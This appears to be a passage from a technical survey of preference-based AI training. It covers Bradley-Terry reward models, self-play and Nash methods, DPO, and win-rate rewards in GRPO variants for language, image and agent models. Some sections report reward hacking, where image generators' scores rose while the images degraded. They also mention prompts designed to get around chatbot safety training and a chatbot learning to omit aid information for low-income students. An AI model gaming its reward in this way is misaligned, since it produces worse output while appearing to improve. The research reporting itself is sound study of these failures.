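Suppose that each response has its own freely adjustable score and that every pair appears equally often in the data. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no further improvement, which for a response x means that

sum over other responses y of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))) = sum over other responses y of w(x, y).

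The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for x if it is compared once with every other response, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same responses, so the scores rank responses by their average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

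Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version also covers fits with a small penalty on large scores, which is needed when the scores would otherwise grow without limit. Maura-Rivero and colleagues restated the theorem in 2025, as did Halpern and colleagues in 2026. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

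Real reward models don't meet these conditions, so the Borda result describes an ideal case. If some responses appear in the data more often than others, results against them count for more. A neural network also can't adjust each score freely, because changing its parameters to fit one response changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can override even a unanimous preference. When scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank a response below one that every rater considers worse.

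Siththaranjan and colleagues were mainly concerned with information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most will prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then learns to leave out the grant, which helps the majority slightly and harms the rest a lot. SPO would not solve this problem. The other content wins 80% of comparisons, so the minimax winner would choose it too.

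Their remedy keeps the reward model but has it estimate a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range indicates that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, penalising responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers.

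### A cycle that the fit gets wrong

To prove that reward-based methods can miss the minimax winner, Swamy and colleagues use the earlier cycle in which A beats B by 0.4, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so that the minimax winner is 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The average win rates are 35% for A, 65% for B and 50% for C, and the Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce them are about −0.417 for A, 0.417 for B and 0 for C. The scores match all three averages but none of the individual comparisons:

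| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 30% |
| B against C | 100% | 60% |
| C against A | 100% | 60% |

If the starting policy is an even mixture, training with a KL penalty gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β·r). C has a higher score than A, so the policy plays C more often than A for any positive β, whereas the minimax winner plays A two and a half times as often as C.

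No value of β comes close to fixing this. The even mixture (β = 0) loses by 0.2 to a rival that always plays B. The least exploitable policy has β at about 3.8 and plays A 3%, B 80% and C 17% of the time. A rival that always plays A still beats it by 0.15, winning 58% of comparisons. As β grows further, the policy approaches always playing B, which loses to A in 70% of comparisons.

The proof in the SPO paper simplifies the scores to 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, because the reward model scores B highest. The resulting policy would play A and C equally often, so it too cannot be the minimax winner. A real Bradley-Terry fit gives A and C different scores, but in the wrong order, so the conclusion still holds.

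The problem is how the scores are fitted, since suitable scores exist. If A and B had equal scores and C's score were 0.92/β lower, the tilted policy would be exactly the minimax winner. But those scores fit the data badly, because they predict that A usually beats C when A always loses to C. The theorem establishes failure only for some combination of preferences and starting policy. With an uneven starting policy, the method could reach the minimax winner by luck.

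Near-copies make the fitted scores even less reliable. If the data contain two wordings of A that tie with each other, the average win rates become 40% for each wording, 53% for B and 67% for C. The reward model's highest-scoring option changes from B to C, although nobody's preferences have changed. The minimax winner still assigns probability 5/12 to B, 1/6 to C and 5/12 to the two wordings of A together.

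Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many other candidates. Its result depends on how similarity between responses is measured. They also warn that minimax winners are stable only when copies of a response are exact, since a slightly better wording of response A would take A's whole share.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty,

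policy(x) = reference(x) × e^(β·r(x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = (1/β) × ln(policy(x) / reference(x)) + (1/β) × ln Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is an implicit score,

s(x) = (1/β) × ln(policy(x) / reference(x)),

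which depends only on the policy being trained and the reference policy. DPO puts s into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy directly until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. (Rafailov and colleagues define β the other way round, so their β is 1/β here.)

DPO solves the same fitting problem in different variables. Sets of scores, up to an added constant, correspond one-to-one with policies that give every response some probability. In the cycle, the best implicit scores are therefore again −0.417, 0.417 and 0, up to that constant, and DPO's best policy is the same tilted one, which plays C more often than A.

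Swamy and colleagues give another proof that DPO fails. They show that the uniform starting policy always fits the comparisons better than the minimax winner does, so DPO never chooses the minimax winner. Both policies make A and B equally likely, so both predict a tie between them. But the minimax winner makes C less likely than A and B. This improves its fit to the preference for B over C, but by less than it worsens its fit to the preference for C over A.

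The equivalence requires perfect optimisation and a policy flexible enough to express whatever the reward model can. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a later paper with the same lead author as SPO. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, the two-stage method and DPO have the same solution for any dataset. The paper then investigates why the two-stage method nevertheless tends to work better.

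### Why the opponent has to move

The fitted scores rank responses by their win rates against the candidates in the data. If both candidates in each pair come from the current policy, the win rate of x is (1 + r_t(x))/2, where r_t is SPO's reward. A reward model refitted perfectly in every round would therefore rank responses exactly as SPO does, although the gaps between scores would differ. When the policy is the minimax winner in the cycle, every option has a win rate of 50%, so the fitted scores are all equal and do not change the policy.

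Swamy and colleagues think that DPO might also find the minimax winner on average in this way, but they don't prove it. Such frequent updates also made their reward model unstable in the three-option experiment. Still, the counterexample covers scores fitted once to a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't rule out every method that uses a reward model.

Pairwise judgments alone are also not enough. Suppose a preference model compares each new response with samples from the starting policy, and the win rate serves as the reward. The opponent never changes, so each response has a fixed expected reward, as it would with a reward model. If the starting policy chooses each response in the cycle equally often, the rewards are −0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Without a penalty, the trained policy would end up always playing B, as it would with the Bradley-Terry scores. SPO avoids this because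 B's reward falls as B becomes more common.

### The effect on average satisfaction

Being hard to beat matters most to people if it also leaves them more satisfied. As noted earlier, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that average satisfaction can fall short of the best possible by a factor of about η/2 for the minimax winner, and about η or more for the response with the highest fitted score. η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in satisfaction. At η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

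With one comparison per person, the exact limit that no method can beat is a factor of

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

At η = 5 this is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best possible average.

The difference is much larger when the policy has to stay within a set KL distance of its starting point, as language models usually do in some form. Gölz and colleagues prove that an equilibrium between two policies under the same constraint keeps the factor of about η/2 for any starting policy and permitted distance. The worst-case factor for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with η, and it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed η if the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently.

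This is probably the best theoretical argument for the game that doesn't depend on cycles being common. But it concerns worst cases, and the populations that produce them may be unusual. Any method that finds the equilibrium also gets the same benefit, whether it trains one policy or two.

### Tasks with a true reward

A task with a true reward for each step should suit a reward model best. Swamy and colleagues tested this case on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In each comparison, the trajectory with the higher total reward won. A Markovian reward model could in principle recover a score for each step that showed which actions had helped, while SPO used only each trajectory's win rate, divided equally among its steps.

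SPO still matched or outperformed learning from a reward model after the same number of simulator steps. Swamy and colleagues connect this result to their proof that SPO converges quickly when one policy is clearly best. That proof covers Hedge on a finite list of policies, not the neural networks in these tests, so the connection is only suggestive.

SPO also used fewer comparisons, about 1 million against 2.5 million for the reward model. SPO ran for 10,000 episodes and made 100 comparisons in each, one for every place in its queue. The reward model was updated about 39,000 times, with a batch of 64 comparisons each time. Neither method's settings had been tuned to save comparisons, and halving the queue length or the number of reward model updates would have halved the corresponding total.

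The counts therefore don't show that SPO needs fewer labels. Lee and colleagues had earlier trained a reward model with only 1,400 labels, using carefully chosen pairs of short clips. Swamy and colleagues also tried training their reward model on comparisons of shorter clips, which helped in some environments and hurt in others.

The researchers also froze the reward model part-way through training, which is closer to how RLHF usually works, and performance consistently declined. This is probably because a robot that keeps learning reaches situations unlike those in the earlier comparisons, so a frozen model can only extrapolate their value. Comparing SPO with ordinary RLHF would therefore mix the benefit of new judgments with the benefit of doing without a reward model. The main experiments separate the two by giving both methods new judgments throughout. When those judgments were based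 on a true reward, the remaining difference was modest.

### Compounding errors

The claim that SPO avoids compounding errors is a comparison with learners that train only on old examples. A driver who learns by copying recordings of perfect laps never sees how to recover after drifting off course. One small mistake puts the driver in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

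Swamy and colleagues give an example with comparisons instead of recordings. A model has to fill the two gaps in "The … orbits around the …" with the words earth, sun or moon. The data contain a single comparison, in which "The moon orbits around the earth" beats "The moon orbits around the sun". Because of imperfect training, the model starts with "moon" most of the time but with "earth" in a small fraction ε of cases. It can fill the second gap in two ways:

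- Policy 1 always writes "earth".
- Policy 2 writes "earth" after "moon" and "sun" after "earth".

Both policies produce the preferred sentence with probability 1 − ε and the rejected one with probability 0. Any method that uses only the probabilities of the recorded sentences, as DPO does, therefore scores them equally. But whenever the first word is "earth", policy 1 produces a sentence saying that the earth orbits around the earth, while policy 2 produces a correct one. If ε is 5%, an average of one in 20 sentences from policy 1 is wrong.

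A learner that samples its own sentences will eventually produce the nonsense, and a competent judge, whether a person, a preference model or a reward model, will mark it down. In their taxonomy of methods, Swamy and colleagues list PPO with a reward model as resistant to compounding errors, just as SPO is. They add that DPO would probably benefit too if it often received new comparisons of its own outputs. The example therefore supports online over offline training, but it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to scores.

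The judge also needs information that the recorded comparison does not contain. A reward model trained from scratch on that one pair would have no basis for rating sentences about the earth. Sampling new sentences helps only if the judge can rate them accurately.

The argument may matter less for language models than for robots. The risk does grow with length, since a model that gets 1% of words wrong makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-word answers. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that practice usually helps by teaching a model to recover from mistakes, and a language model cannot delete a word it has already written unless it has some way to backtrack. The moon example is favourable to the argument because the right second word can still rescue the sentence.

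### Which ingredient gives which advantage

SPO combines several changes to ordinary RLHF. It judges fresh samples from the current policy, compares complete trajectories, uses pairwise comparisons instead of scores, and sets the policy against itself in a game. Most of its claimed advantages depend on only one or two of these changes:

| Claimed advantage | Ingredient responsible | Can a method with a reward model have it? |
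|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compounding errors | Fresh samples | Yes, if training is online |
| Judgments that keep up with the policy | Fresh samples with new labels | Yes, if the model keeps learning |
| Preferences about a whole episode | Whole-trajectory judgment | Yes, if the model scores the whole episode |
| Ability to represent a cycle | Pairwise comparison | Not with fixed scores |
| An unbeaten mixture when preferences are cyclic | Pairwise comparison and the game | Possibly, if it is refitted constantly |
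| Better worst-case average satisfaction | The game | Not with scores fitted once |
| No extra model to train | A judge that answers unlimited questions | No |

Reward models for language models normally score the prompt and complete response together, so they already judge whole trajectories. SPO's success on the last-quarter rule therefore provides little evidence about language models. The table omits robustness to noisy labels because none of the four ingredients provides it.

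SPO's goal differs most from that of a reward model in the two rows that involve the game. Both differences depend on the preferences. If a single score explains the preferences, SPO and an unconstrained reward-based method favour the same response, and the choice between them depends on the resources they need and how easy they are to train. The resources needed depend mainly on how many judgments are available.

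### When labels are scarce

When human labels are too scarce for SPO's many queries, a learned preference model has to replace the raters. This version is untested, and it brings back the extra model that SPO was supposed to remove, along with that model's errors.

Training the preference model makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

−ln(½ × (P(winner, loser) + 1)).

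Swamy and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model is strictly more general than a reward model, since it can represent any preferences that scores can, and also cyclic ones. They also consider it more natural to fit a pairwise model to pairwise data.

A general preference model has more to learn than a reward model. For a thousand responses, a reward model has to learn only 999 independent score differences, while a preference model has to cover 499,500 pairs. With 10,000 labels, at most about 2% of those pairs would have been judged. A neural network doesn't learn each pair separately, so the task is easier than these counts imply. Still, the extra flexibility is useful only if the data contain cycles or other patterns that scores can't capture. Bakshi and colleagues found almost no benefit from allowing cycles when modeling Chatbot Arena votes.

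Small errors in the preference model do limited harm. Suppose its predictions are off by at most ε for every pair. If no rival beats a mixture according to the model, then no rival actually beats it by more than ε, because the mixture's true and predicted results against any rival differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the strongest rival wins at most 55% of comparisons.

No training set guarantees that every prediction is accurate, and optimisation favours responses that the model overrates. If a preference model mistakenly gives a bad response a 51% chance of beating each alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner under the model, and the minimax winner is the policy that always picks it. A reward model that overrates a bad response causes the same failure. SPO's reward changes as the policy changes, but that doesn't help because the mistaken comparisons stay the same. Swamy and colleagues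 list uncertainty in learned preference functions among the problems for future research.

Some evidence suggests that training a reward model first helps even when it adds no new information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this on summaries of online posts, using the Pythia family of small language models. DPO trained one policy directly on human comparisons. For the online version, a reward model was trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each post, and DPO trained it on the pair that the reward model rated best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version led by roughly 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied.

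The reward model cannot have added human judgments that were not already in the data. The paper's explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can be learned more reliably than a policy from the same data. Training then only has to consider policies that a fairly simple reward model scores highly. Several results fit this explanation. Much smaller reward models were nearly as good at picking the best summary from a batch. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier.

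The advantage also disappeared when judging was no longer easier than writing. Online training improved the win rate by about 1% at most when summaries were only two words long, and not at all when the comparisons were based on word overlap with a human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary already to judge by that overlap, so it could write that summary itself.

These experiments used reward models and did not include SPO or a preference model. The same reasoning would apply to a learned preference model if comparing two answers is also easier than writing a good one. In that case, doing without a learned judge helps only when real judgments are easy to obtain, as they were in the robot experiments. The 2025 paper recommends research into pairwise preference models that do not assume transitivity, because they may be better judges for online training.

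## Win-rate rewards for language and image models

Swamy and colleagues proposed a version of SPO for prompts that scores each response by its average result against the model's other responses, but they never tested it. Other researchers have since used the same reward or close variants to train language models, image generators and research agents.

### Fitting the update directly

For single responses, SPO's theoretical update multiplies each response's probability by e^(η·r_t) and rescales. In logarithms, the new policy satisfies

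ln(p_(t+1)(y) / p_t(y)) = η·r_t(y) − ln Z_t,

where Z_t is the rescaling constant. A network can therefore learn the update by matching the left side to the right on sampled responses, without a reinforcement learning algorithm. Three methods from 2024 do this in different ways. SPPO fits one response at a time by least squares. On the scale used here it sets ln Z_t to zero, which is exact if all responses tie. REBEL fits the difference between two responses to the difference between their rewards, so ln Z_t cancels. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, also uses differences, but it converts both sides to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy between them.

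All three depend on how confident the judge is, and *S-SPPO* (2026) focuses on overconfident judgments between near-identical responses. For example, if two wordings of one answer should split wins 51 to 49, Hedge needs the 230 rounds calculated earlier to settle on the slightly better one. If the judge instead gives one wording a 95% chance of winning, the same shift takes six rounds. The policy then loses its variety over a difference that few people would notice, and this happens just as fast if the judge has picked the worse wording.

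### A re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

The practical version of DNO replaces the exact win rates with ratings from a stronger model, the teacher. Each of its rounds has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, and add one response written by the teacher.
2. Have the teacher rate all of them together against a rubric.
3. Form pairs in which one response scores well and the other clearly worse, and mix in some pairs from earlier rounds.
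4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

In their largest run, Rosset and colleagues brought a model with seven billion parameters to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the method from its published description and applied it to two other models. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured win rates against GPT-4o on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning that a regression adjusts them for the judge's preference for longer answers:

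| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length in characters, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 2,237 and 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 1,375 and 7,506 |

DPO on a fixed data set reached only 37.0% and 7.1%. The trained Llama model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% under the same procedure, though the two models were not compared directly with each other.

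These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the final comparisons. A student that learned to write like GPT-4o might have won more comparisons without becoming more useful. Tsai and colleagues also trained with open-weight teachers, which preserved 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. GPT-4o still judged those results, so this controls only for the ratings. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the Mistral answers grew so long that the length adjustment may not be reliable for them.

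Much of the improvement came from the teacher's own responses. In a separate set of runs, Llama reached 43.9% with the full method and 37.0% without those responses. The version without them, which is closer to self-play, still scored 5.3 points above the untrained model. Increasing the samples per prompt from one to seven made little difference, with all results within 2.1 points of one another.

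The practical method also departs from the theory because the teacher scores all six candidate responses in one query instead of comparing them in pairs. The scores put them in a single order, apart from ties, so the training pairs for a prompt cannot contain a cycle, even if the teacher's pairwise choices would have formed one.

The DPO loss is another approximation. DNO measures rewards as win probabilities, so two rewards differ by at most 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the better response at most a 73% chance of winning. The DPO loss treats that response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large gap, but a two-point gap on a rubric doesn't measure a difference in win rate. When Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap from one to five points, the final win rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

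Finally, the guarantee covers the average policy, while Tsai and colleagues evaluated individual checkpoints, as nearly everyone does. Exact DNO updates also ensure that each policy beats the one before it. This is a weak guarantee when preferences are cyclic, because each policy can beat its predecessor without improving overall.

### Win rates among images

A more direct approach keeps reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. GRPO samples a group of K responses to each prompt and scores each one. It then computes

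advantage of i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Since the algorithm already samples a group, a win rate within that group needs no further samples.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, applied this to FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator. It draws eight images for each prompt, a judge compares every pair, and the reward of image i is

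w_i = (number of other images that i beats) / (K − 1).

This reward is the same as the one in SPO's prompt version, except that it ranges from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference.

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the images get worse. With the reward model HPSv2, the images became garishly oversaturated and their quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. Training on win rates avoided both problems.

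To find out why, Wang and colleagues also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward but turned its scores into win rates, so that an image beat every image with a lower score. They measured how well images followed their prompts on two benchmarks, their own UniGenBench and the older GenEval:

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
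| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The win rates in the third row are computed from scores, so they are always transitive, yet this version already drifted much less towards dark images. Part of the benefit of win rates is therefore unrelated to cyclic preferences.

But the numerical gain from that step was small. On UniGenBench, win rates account for 0.7 of the 5.8 points between the second row and the last, and the new judge for the rest. That judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from UnifiedReward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing pairs from the effect of having a better judge. The largest improvements over UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (34.4 to 47.1) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (32.1 to 44.1).

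Wang and colleagues attribute the hacking to an "illusory advantage". Reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO divides by the small standard deviation, which turns tiny score differences into large advantages. They expect win rates to help because these spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but normalisation removes that spread, so it can't be the full explanation. For example, scores of 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and both sets produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

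The two rewards differ only when scores are unevenly spaced. If the last score is 3.50 instead of 3.13, its advantage rises to 1.73 and the other three images all get about −0.6. With win rates, the top image still gets 1.34. So a more likely explanation is that win rates limit the influence of outliers, such as an image that scores far above the others because of a weakness in the reward model.

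Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, but the trained model kept about four fifths of its improvement over the original model. This result is more encouraging than SPO's robot experiments, where noise made SPO perform worse than the reward model in some environments.

### Tournaments among agents

Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of compute when each response is a long report. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to rank a group of responses with less compute. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to plan trips and write research reports using search tools. Repeated scores for the same trajectory varied about as much as scores for different trajectories, so much of the reward was noise.

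Their judge reads two complete trajectories, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and scores both. It does this in both orders to cancel order bias. The method then ranks the group and gives a trajectory with r others ahead of it a reward of

1 − r / (K − 1).

If the comparisons contain no cycles or ties, this equals the win rate. Zhang and colleagues used groups of eight to test five ways of obtaining the ranking. The last column shows how often the trained model's travel plans beat reference plans, averaged over five kinds of request. Before this training, the model's plans won 16.4% of the time.

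| Design | How it ranks | Comparisons for 8 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Each trajectory meets one reference sample | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Trajectories with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two defeats eliminate a trajectory | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor round, then a knockout bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | Every pair meets | 28 | 32.9% |

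The fourth design did well because it seeds the bracket. The policy first produces one trajectory by always choosing the most likely next token, and each of the other seven is compared with it once. The results determine the seeds, and the bracket pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so two strong trajectories rarely meet in the first round. Seeded elimination came within half a point of the round robin with half the comparisons. It did better on two of the five kinds of request, which suggests that differences of this size are no larger than the noise.

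With groups of 16, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning, while GRPO with ordinary scores won 16.4%. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%. But the comparison favoured ArenaRL, because its judge was given the reasoning and tool calls while GRPO's judge was given only the final answers. The GRPO model also produced valid reports for only 17 of the 100 research prompts, compared with 99 for ArenaRL, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on very few answers. The experiments show that the full method works much better than scoring final answers, but not how much of the difference comes from ranking.

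*Tournament-GRPO* offers a cleaner comparison, since every method used the same judge and the same rubrics. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. In its simplest design, a random knockout bracket pairs the reports, each win earns a point, and the process repeats several times. The rewards are the total points, rescaled so that the best report in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The study also trained a model on plain win rates from all pairs, and five models on scores:

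| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours for the first epoch | Result after epoch 1 | Result after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, best of five methods | 8 or more | 11.5 on average | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One bracket | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two brackets | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three brackets | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four brackets | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

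Plain win rates beat every scoring method after the first epoch, but the best scoring method had caught up by the end of the second. The brackets did even better in most cases, and the best design, which used groups of four with eight repeats, reached 55.1.

However, the results vary erratically with the number of repeats. Three brackets led after the first epoch and fell behind in the second, while four brackets did the opposite. Additional brackets mainly average out randomness in the draw, so these reversals probably reflect differences between training runs. The study trained most configurations only once. The headline result is also the best score among ten tournament settings on the same benchmark. A second judge, not used in training, also rated tournaments above plain win rates. After the first epoch, models trained with groups of four and one to four repeats scored between 38.6 and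 43.1 with this judge, compared with 35.5 for plain win rates. Both judges rated two and four repeats above one and three.

If brackets have an advantage, their different reward may explain it. With eight reports in a clear order and a perfect judge, the second-best report wins 86% of its comparisons in a round robin, but in a random bracket it earns on average only 48% as many points as the best one. For the fourth-best report, these figures are 57% and 23%. A bracket therefore concentrates the reward on the best sample, while a win rate also rewards being slightly above average. Only the win rate is an unbiased estimate of the reward in SPO's theorem, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to brackets.

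### What the comparisons cost

Comparing all pairs in a group of K takes K(K − 1)/2 judgments, while scoring each member takes K. For a group of eight, that is 28 judgments instead of 8, and for a group of 16, it is 120 instead of 16. A knockout bracket takes only K − 1 comparisons and ArenaRL's seeded version takes 2K − 2, so in both the number of comparisons grows linearly with K.

The effect on training time depends on how the work is organised. Wang and colleagues measured the time their judge took per training step, with four prompts in each step:

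| Group size | Scores | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 requests, 3 seconds | 112 requests, 7 seconds |
| 16 | 64 requests, 5 seconds | 480 requests, 22 seconds |

For 16 images, comparing all pairs took 7.5 times as many requests but only 4.4 times as long, because the judge processes many requests in parallel. The request counts imply that the judge compared each pair in only one order. This halves the number of requests compared with using both orders, but leaves any order bias in the rewards.

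The slowdown was greater with long reports. In the Tournament-GRPO experiments, comparing all pairs took almost eight times as long as scoring. A single bracket took more than five times as long even though it used fewer judge calls than scoring, so the number of calls is a poor predictor of running time. Each call processes two long reports instead of one, and the later rounds of a bracket can't start until the earlier ones finish.

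Practical DNO needs far fewer queries because the teacher rates all candidates at once. Tsai and colleagues recorded about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o for 64,000 prompts, half of them to write the teacher's responses, and a full run took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs. However, the ratings can't express a cyclic preference, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What the group average does to a win rate

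GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward to reduce noise. This is safe when each reward depends only on its own response, because the other rewards then contain no information about that response. Win rates violate this condition because a strong response lowers the win rates of the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences.

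They describe each response by two quantities. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality is the total reward that the other responses in its group can expect, given that it is there. The true gradient of the group's average reward follows

own value + externality.

With GRPO, the expected update instead follows

own value − externality / (K − 1).

GRPO thus rewards a response for lowering the rewards of the others. This defeats the purpose of rewards meant to make a group diverse, but it is harmless for win rates.

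Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the K win rates in a group always add up to K/2 and their mean is one half, however good the responses are. An antisymmetric reward only moves credit from one response to another. The externality of a response is therefore a constant minus its own value, and the two cancel in the true gradient. An algorithm that correctly maximised the group's average win rate would learn nothing. GRPO learns because it treats the other responses as fixed opponents, and SPO similarly needs a frozen copy of the policy.

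Substituting this externality into GRPO's formula gives

own value × (1 + 1/(K − 1)) = own value × K/(K − 1),

apart from a constant that has no effect on the update. Subtracting the mean therefore only rescales a win rate relative to an ordinary reward. If the win rate is the only reward, this amounts to a slightly different step size. The factor matters when a developer adds an ordinary score to the win rate. The win rate then counts twice as much as intended with groups of two, and 14% more with groups of eight. Wang and colleagues combined the two in one experiment, where they added a score for how well an image matches its prompt. Their version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so these exact factors don't apply to it.

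Gao and colleagues also prove that the update generally follows no fixed objective. In rock-paper-scissors, a Hedge learner with very small steps circles the even mixture and returns to its starting point, which would be impossible if every step climbed the same function. The exception is when P is exactly the difference between two scores, in which case the update climbs the average score. Because a fixed objective of that kind would rank options in a single order, it could not represent a cycle, so the lack of one is not in itself a defect.

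The analysis has a practical consequence for developers who want to keep a policy's samples varied. Suppose they add a bonus for responses that differ from the others in the group. GRPO then applies only a fraction

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of the bonus's true weight. This is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and 43% for groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues confirmed such predictions by training a nine-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority's answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08. These runs rewarded the model for matching a distribution, so the results for win rates remain theoretical. Team-GRPO could not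 learn from win rates alone, since no response can change the group's total win rate.

### Cycles inside a group

When three responses form a perfect cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, each wins one comparison and loses one. Their win rates are all one half, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This is the right outcome if the policy already produces the three equally often. But if it plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, a group of three still has an 18% chance of containing one of each and contributing nothing. The policy learns only from uneven groups, such as two rocks and a paper.

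A subtler problem is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies differences in win rate most in the least orderly groups. In a group of four with a clear order and no ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the division has the same effect on every such group. In the earlier example where D loses to B and C but beats A, two responses have a win rate of 2/3 and two have 1/3. The standard deviation is less than half as large, so GRPO amplifies the differences more than twice as much, even though the cycle may result from only a few careless verdicts. Training without this division, as Gao and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

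If three responses form a cycle, a bracket still ranks one of them first, and which one depends on the pairings. With random pairings, this adds noise that averages out over many groups. ArenaRL instead bases the pairings on how each response fares against one reference trajectory, so the same kind of response could benefit every time.

None of these training experiments tests intransitive preferences. Tsai and colleagues say so for DNO, and the experiments with Pref-GRPO, ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO measure only whether the final outputs improve. The direct evidence for language models is still the small colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, in which SPO produced each of three options with cyclic preferences about a third of the time.

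A first check would be cheap, because any method that compares all pairs already collects the necessary data. In a group of K responses without ties, a triple is free of cycles exactly when one of its members beats the other two. If response i has v_i wins, it beats both others in v_i(v_i − 1)/2 triples, so

number of cycles = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − sum over i of v_i(v_i − 1)/2.

A group of eight samples contains 56 triples, and a judge that picked each winner at random would make 14 of them cyclic on average. The win rates used as rewards are enough to compute the actual number for each group. Comparing this number between runs, or between early and late training, would show whether cycles become more common as the samples grow more alike. The judge would also have to repeat some comparisons to distinguish real cycles from inconsistent verdicts.
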